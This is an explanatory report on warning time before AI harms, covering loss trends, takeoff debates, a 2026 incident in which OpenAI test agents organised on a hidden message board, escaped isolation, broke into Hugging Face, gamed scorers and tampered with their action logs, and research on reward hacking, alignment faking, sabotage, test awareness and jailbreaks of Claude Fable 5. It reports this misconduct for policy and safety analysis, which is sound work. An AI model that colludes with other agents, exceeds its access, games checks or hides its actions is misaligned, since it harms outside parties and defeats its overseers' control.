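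A regulator that used particular levels of loss as warning signs might have little time to act between them. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) cites Pachocki's loss figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

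But nobody has shown that a given drop in loss brings a given gain in dangerous ability. METR notes that improvement on two broader measures of ability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, has not sped up as improvement in loss has. In a short research note on December 5, it suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could then predict text better but gain less from long reasoning. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

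The opposite happened in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast from about April of that year, around the time companies turned to RL and reasoning models. As with GPT-4o and o3, a large gain in ability could come with hardly any change in pretraining loss. A regulator would have missed that acceleration if it watched only the loss, and might have missed the one in 2026 if it watched only the index.

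In 2024, capabilities jumped and then began to improve faster. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-time improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. A regulator could have adjusted to the faster pace within a few months, but the jump would have come before the regulator had any data on the new type of model.

Companies may also go through such changes at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later, an inspector who saw several companies' training methods and understood the first acceleration might have expected the second. A single trend line for the whole industry would have hidden it.

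### Gradual or abrupt progress

An older argument about how AI will develop underlies the dispute over these results. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made a well-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse at it, because that one would also be worth a lot of money. The world would therefore see the effects of weaker AI first. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

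Yudkowsky expects a sharper break. One of his main examples is the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic structure, yet only humans have built spacecraft. On this view, a modest improvement can have enormous effects once it crosses some threshold, and smooth progress beforehand does not show where the threshold is. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for ability in science or technology. AI companies do try to make their models useful for such work, so he expects the models to get better at it at every stage.

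Christiano and Yudkowsky have disagreed on at least one forecast whose outcome is now known. In exchanges in 2021 and 2022, Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Both thought it unlikely, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a small shift.

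The hacking results fit Christiano's picture better in one respect, because weaker versions came first. Opus 4.6 got halfway through AISI's 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview later finished. GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview, and Sol solved some of the problems that Astra later solved more often. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, as a notable jump in its own right.

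On the other hand, researchers who study these abilities have repeatedly underestimated the next model. Thesis9 reports that AISI has kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that nobody can tell from a curve, even a smooth one, when a model will be able to do something qualitatively new. AISI first saw models do original research on its networks in the same test that they beat.

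Mythos Preview may have been both a jump and part of a faster trend. dprkay (2026) reached that view in *dprkay's Shortform* after redrawing METR's graph of Anthropic's models in several ways. A jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the points well, but other lines also fit well because there are so few points.

A regulator can run out of time even if Christiano is right. He defines gradual change in terms of years of economic growth, whereas a regulator's response time is measured in days and weeks. A model seven months ahead of the trend would not be visible on a chart of economic history. Yet Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview only six weeks before its release, and by Epoch AI's figures its final version was about four months of normal progress ahead of the early checkpoint that AISI had tested.

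The disagreement will matter more if AI takes over the research that produces new AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links. Better models must do more research work, that work must speed up research as a whole, and faster research must produce better models. He thinks recent evidence shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computers for experiments, and a shortage could slow research even if AI could do all the thinking. He estimates that extra work by AI has already made research about twice as fast without a shortage of computers holding it back, though he thinks one still could later.

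## Does dangerous behaviour show before it does harm?

A hacking test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack a network. The result is little evidence of whether the model would attack one unasked. Researchers call what a model can do its *capability* and what it tends to do its *propensity*. Capability is enough when a criminal uses the model, because the criminal supplies the bad intention. For a model to do harm that nobody asked for, it needs the capability, the propensity and an opportunity.

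Tendencies are harder to test because they change with the situation. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked off-limits computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Its weights were the same, so presumably it could still have carried out the attacks.

A regulator can stop an AI model's dangerous tendency from doing harm only if the tendency first shows in a milder form and someone notices and understands it.

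### From the first message to the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents doing damage that nobody intended. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with safeguards against hacking switched off. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet.

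OpenAI and METR published separate accounts on August 26. METR wrote its account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file | 58 days before |
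| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI notices such messages and forbidden internet access | 44 days before |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but the test continues | 12 days before |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down | 4 days before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 2 days before |
| July 9 | Agents enter the first outside system | Intrusion begins |
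| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | 7 days after |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | 10 days after |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | 12 days after |

On June 27, the staff on call traced the alert to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the internal network, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, they found much more serious damage, so they shut down the service that the agents had taken over, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Within a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

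The repair had removed an opportunity for the behaviour but not the tendency towards it. Some of the agents that built the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

The agents gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group.

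Many of the agents had been given problems that, according to OpenAI, no model has ever solved. There are 198 of these among the test's 898 problems, and they made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the board. The agents tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing their work.

Hugging Face noticed the agents' attack on it and cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI never caught this attack directly. The alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected the two incidents the next day.

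### Was there time to stop it?

The alert on June 27 gave a lead time of 12 days. OpenAI's response to a later alert, on July 19, suggests how much of that time it would have needed. The later alert came just after noon, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. By July 25 OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On July 29, ten days after the second alert, it shut down one last checkpoint from the same family of models. Even at that pace, a halt begun on June 27 would have been complete by July 7.

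After July 5, only four days were left, which was enough time to keep the test switched off but not to repeat the full shutdown. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, the warning was useless to anyone who needed a meeting to decide, because the agents went from running their first commands on one of its machines to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

The figure of 58 days from the first message depends on which events mark the start and the end. Counting from April 20, when agents first left a file in the shared service, gives 80 days, though nobody would halt a training run over a stray file. OpenAI also reports that on May 13, one day after the first message, an agent in training used an outsider's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. A regulator that counted any unauthorized use of an outsider's account as harm would therefore have had only one day's notice.

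### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing, including the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It found that several kinds of bad behaviour had increased while it was training the models involved.

An agent receives a task that it can't do as intended, perhaps because a file is missing, and finds a way around the problem that breaks the rules. The scorer checks only the result and gives a reward, so reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to try the same thing again. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to reach the original and copied it.

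OpenAI charted two of these behaviours over a training run. Agents probed the systems around them more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as those sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have.

How early anyone could notice such a rise depends on how many records they check. Suppose a model attacks the system around it in 1 of every 100,000 attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5. The rate takes about 17 rounds to reach 1 percent, and only 11 more to reach 50 percent. Someone who checks 300 attempts per round has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack once the rate reaches 1 percent. Someone who checks 30,000 has the same chance at 0.01 percent, which gives them about 23 rounds' notice,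 rather than 11, before the rate reaches 50 percent. Real training is less regular, but the example shows how a tendency that grows at a constant rate can seem to appear suddenly.

The evidence on how the behaviour developed comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and had records of about 1,300 agents' work, though many of the records had small gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

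### Ignored warnings or hindsight?

Warning signs are easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Judging by the dates, OpenAI appears to have had ample warning and failed to act on it, but there is a reasonable case that its staff could not have recognised the signs at the time.

Cheating by AI models is common and usually harmless. OpenAI says that all of today's leading models do it, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of the code. More serious incidents are not rare either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. A company that halted its work after every such case would stop often, and almost always over something that would have caused no harm. The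 FAA had a similar problem picking out four broken bearings from more than 20,000 service disruptions a year.

Before the Hugging Face incident, no one had seen a large group of agents organize an attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate it, titled her article *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She considers the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.

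This defence works for the first message, on May 12, which was a request for a missing file. It is weaker for late May, when a team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access. It fails for June 27, because the staff who answered the alert had found the message board and knew that the agents were using the test to probe the company's network. They therefore knew that the agents were not isolated as intended, whether or not they could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

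The information also did not reach the right people. By July 5 and 6, staff on call had known about the message board for more than a week, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or what it meant. At Davis-Besse, too, the people who saw the signs were not the people who might have understood them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

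Better monitoring would have helped, but it would have given much less warning than the 58 days the timeline might suggest. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That should be enough time, because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. But OpenAI estimated the warning time after it knew what to look for.

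All of this concerns warning inside the company. The public, and any regulator without a presence at OpenAI or a right to prompt reports, learned of the models' involvement 12 days after the models entered the first outside system.

A periodic inspection might or might not have caught the behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the period it covered ended on March 16, eight weeks before the first message. A second month-long assessment three months later would have covered the time when a team at OpenAI noticed the messages.

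### Misbehaviour that sets in sharply

In OpenAI's records, some of the bad behaviour built up over a training run. Experiments at Anthropic and elsewhere have produced more abrupt changes.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, wider misbehaviour also rose sharply on every test they used to measure it, although the training tasks involved only programming.

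When the researchers asked this model to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its private reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' values.

Barnett and Thiergart worried about cases like this, in which an early sign and the danger it should warn of share a cause and appear together. Cheating gave no advance notice of the wider misbehaviour. It could still have prompted a halt before any harm, because a model that becomes willing to sabotage code during training has not yet been given any important code to sabotage. That safety margin depends on how well the developer isolates the model. In the OpenAI case, agents still in training had already reached the internet.

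Cheating was also an unreliable sign of how much a model would misbehave in other ways. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour was 75 to 90 percent lower than that of a model not told this. A regulator that knew only the rate of cheating could not have told the two models apart.

Other researchers have watched the change more closely in small models. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, about 20 percent of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were harmful. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with bad medical advice,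 risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 percent of their models' answers were harmful, while 99 percent were coherent. One of the models had only half a billion weights.

Turner and colleagues also trained only a very small addition to the model, so that they could track how it changed from step to step. The addition changed direction over a short stretch of training, and the harmful behaviour emerged at the same time. They call this a phase transition, after the sudden change when water freezes.

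Even this sort of change may come with a little warning. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) tracked the *gradient norm*, which measures how strongly the training data is pushing the weights to change, and found that it peaked before the model's behaviour shifted. Like Howe's alarm for induction, the peak is a sign inside the model that comes before any change a tester would see in its answers.

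These experiments probably make the onset look sharper than it would be in ordinary training. The small models were trained almost entirely on harmful examples, and Anthropic's model had already been trained on text describing the cheats. A commercial model trains on a huge mixture of tasks, only some of which reward bad behaviour. But nobody has published a record of a commercial training run that would rule out a sharp change. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its argument that the risk is low.

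### Why a clean test may mislead

A regulator that tests a finished model for bad behaviour may miss it, because the model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

In 2025, models were already fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

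A test can become much less informative if a bad model recognizes it. For example, a regulator might think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would behave badly in real use. If its test catches a bad model 90 percent of the time and never fails a good one, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2 percent. But if a bad model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches it only 18 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 17 percent.

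Whether this happens in practice is disputed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability by Britain's AISI. In 9 of 43 attempts, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In one attempt, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models had been trained better or had realized that they were being tested. A regulator would need to know which, because only better training would carry over to real use.

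But a model that recognizes a test may still misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored, and the scoring led them to cheat. At least a fifth of those whose records METR examined wanted to tamper with the record of their own actions. About 7 percent succeeded in a small way, by making it appear that they had run a different command. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and they didn't alter their written reasoning, so anyone who read it could see what they intended. But an inspector who relied only on the record of commands could have been misled.

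A model can also do real harm because it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 records, and announced them on July 30. Evidence of the fourth had existed since January 2026, but the search missed it because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that case in August, about seven months after it happened, while preparing records for METR. It then searched 481 million records, used Claude to check the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

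The most direct judgment on whether such methods would reveal a dangerous model comes from METR's October 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

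Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. This conclusion applies only to the models they considered, because a more capable successor with the same tendencies could pass the same tests and be much more dangerous.

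## How much time is left once a model is released?

Airlines receive a new type of aircraft one delivery at a time, but a hosted model can reach users in most countries on its first day. All those users use the same model, with the same faults.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone with access, and fewer people will have tried the model. But some organizations adopted it within days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals, companies and researchers were already using it.

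ChatGPT took five days to gain its first million users in 2022, which seemed very fast at the time. It started with no users, whereas Fable 5 was released in products that people already had. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans could use it at no extra charge until June 22. After that, they would have to pay for their usage until Anthropic could include the model in those plans again, perhaps because the company was short of computers to run it.

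Suppose users send a newly released model 50 million requests a day, and one request in 10 million triggers a dangerous fault. Testers who make 100,000 attempts before the release have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. Users will trigger it about five times on the first day. If the developer then takes 30 days to assess the fault and withdraw the model, there will be about 150 more cases, compared with about five if it takes one day.

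A large public suffers from a model's faults but also finds them quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes Amodei as saying that some of a model's abilities become known only after a developer has deployed it to a million people.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government halted Fable 5 three days after its release. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

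| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way around its safeguards |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
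| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told the government several times when the model was coming out, and the government did not object.

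The weakness came to light when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

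Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's report led to the directive, but it is less clear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If that is true, the government had arranged a useful second check. Otherwise, it learned of the problem because a chief executive happened to be on the phone, which a regulator could not count on happening again.

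The 90-minute deadline is the least certain detail. Axios and Fortune both attribute it to sources on Anthropic's side, and Anthropic leaves it out of its public accounts. Axios' source said the 90 minutes began with the 1 pm phone call, and that officials gave no details of the threat. The Decoder counts them from the written order, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's statement that the order took effect immediately. In either version, users still had access hours after the deadline.

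Officials also deny acting without warning. They say they spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or take the model down, and that he refused.

### How serious was the weakness?

The government feared that the technique let users reach some of the hacking ability that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. According to a Semafor report that Nolan describes, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

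Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. When it later tested this more fully, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous October, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

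Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network normally ask.

Based on the public evidence, the weakness was probably minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but it named the models that could do the same thing, so others can check its claim. The government's letter gave no details of the danger.

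A quick halt can still be reasonable. The government decided about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and Anthropic then spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and others. If the review had come first, the model would have stayed available throughout, even if it was dangerous. Halting first avoided that risk, but everyone lost access to the model for 18 days over what may have been a false alarm.

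Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no developer could release anything, because all existing safeguards have such weaknesses. That is a good argument against treating every jailbreak as an emergency, but some are emergencies, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to identify them.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

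- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

The last two measures directly affect the lead time. A prompt that works on the first try and is already circulating online may leave a regulator only hours to act, while a technique that needs a skilled user and many attempts leaves more time. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, even if it was easy to use.

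### A quick halt and a late warning

Anthropic shut Fable 5 down worldwide about 4 hours and 40 minutes after the directive arrived, which is the value of X in the lead-time formula. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can withdraw a hosted model about as quickly as regulators would want.

A narrower halt would have taken longer. The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig points out that businesses could lose a service built on Fable 5 even if all the staff using it were American.

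The government also decided quickly, but Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials also already distrusted Anthropic because of a dispute over which organizations could use Mythos. A regulator that had never considered halting a model might need much longer than a day.

A regulator might also hesitate more as users came to depend on a model. After the shutdown of Fable 5, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was shut down, but a regulator that wanted to withdraw a model after six months would have to consider how many hospitals and companies could manage without it.

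But the halt came after release, so users kept anything they had already obtained. A criminal who got working attack code out of Fable 5 on June 10 would still have had it on June 13. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 usage data for 30 days, which gives investigators a chance to find such cases afterward.

Weeks of testing may have missed Amazon's technique because it was too minor to stand out. Anthropic had deliberately set its safeguards to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and it believes the technique let through harmless ones. It had also said at launch that people would probably find some ways around the safeguards. But a serious weakness could also be missed in testing and found after release, because many more people are then looking for one.

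Anthropic's fix was a better *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more innocent programming requests than the old one did. Because everyone uses the same hosted model, the company could add the classifier for every user without asking anyone to install an update.

### Releasing a model in stages

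A developer can choose to let a hosted model spread more slowly, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar help. It then added about 40 more American software companies, in consultation with US security agencies. Herrera and Nolan report that the government later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. By June several hundred had access. The public got Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, nine weeks after the first release.

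In the earlier example, users sent 50 million requests a day. If the developer first limits access to 1 percent of that traffic, users will send 7 million requests in two weeks. A fault that appears once in 10 million requests then has an even chance of appearing in those two weeks. If the developer needs another week to assess it, there is about a one-in-three chance of another case during that week. After a full release, a week would bring an average of 35 more cases.

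This works only if the first users resemble the later ones. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview's first users because it trusted them, so they were unlikely to attempt what a criminal would. Mythos 5, the version for selected organizations, also has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A company can learn a great deal from trusted customers about what a model can do, but their use is a poor test of the safeguards meant for everyone else.

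A limited release can also expand after it is approved. After the government approved the 111 organizations, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. Cutting off one firm is much easier than withdrawing a model from the public, but the government first had to know which organizations had access.

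On June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration had asked for the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so any preview probably lasted only a few weeks.

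Anthropic restored access to its own models in a similar order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, before the public got Fable 5 back on July 1.

### When nobody can recall the copies

No one could have halted Fable 5 in this way if Anthropic had published its weights. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off other people's copies, add a classifier to them or see how people are using them. Users can also remove the safeguards (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

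A regulator can still get a warning from another company's model before a dangerous model's weights are public. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so when a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, the regulator may have about that long before anyone can download a model that has it too.

Epoch AI finds that, on its broad index of abilities, open-weight models have been four months behind the most advanced models on average since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in the spring that one leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

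AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. In its tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

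The lag may have stopped shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. But Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not form a single trend.

The choice of test can make a large difference to the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind the leaders on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may be training their models on public tests or similar material, which would make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

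NAVAIR's rule is to plan for the shortest interval, so a regulator should count on at most about four months, and sometimes less. No model had finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack before April 2026. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish the weights, finished it in one of ten attempts. If a single success is enough to worry about, the lag was a little over three months. The lag for reliable success was longer, since the best hosted models were by then finishing six or seven attempts in ten.

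### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Testers also had only a short time to examine Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released it as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, which left four days for anyone to act on the result before that deadline.

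The result was fairly reassuring. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. When asked to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never got code of its choice to run on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed all 32 steps once, which suggests it could attack a small, poorly defended company network if someone gave it a way in.

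The testers finished in a week, which is quick for such an assessment, partly because they ran only a selection of their hacking tests. A model close to the danger threshold would have needed more careful work. If the testers had found a serious danger on the seventh day, Moonshot would have had four days to read the evidence, question it and decide to keep the weights private. The British and American testers could not have made that decision for Moonshot, a Chinese company.

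Most governments can therefore use the lag more to prepare for the open-weight model than to halt it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws that the hosted model has found, and their customers can install the fixes. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves them less time. There might be no lag at all if a leading company published the weights of its best model or thieves stole them.

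### Do the effects spread more slowly than the model?

A model can be available long before it has large effects on society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform society, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals and other organizations where mistakes have serious consequences have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly.

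Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since, but the distinction still applies to Fable 5. Hundreds of millions of people could open it in June, but they had not reorganized their work around it by the third day.

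By this argument, a regulator would have a good deal of time to act if a harm depends on many organizations relying on a model. For example, a model that gives subtly bad advice about drug doses would do most of its damage after hospitals had built it into their routines, so a regulator might have months after the release to notice the fault and halt the model.

Slow adoption gives much less protection against harms that need only a few users. Suppose 100 million people can use a model and one in a million of them, or 100 people, would use it for a serious attack. By the time 1 percent of the 100 million have tried the model, they will include one attacker on average. In reality, attackers might well be among the first to try it.

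Epoch AI tested a harm of this kind in October 2026, using the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish the repaired code for a security flaw before users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to work out what the flaw was, then attack people who still have the old version. This used to take skill and time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have to click once.

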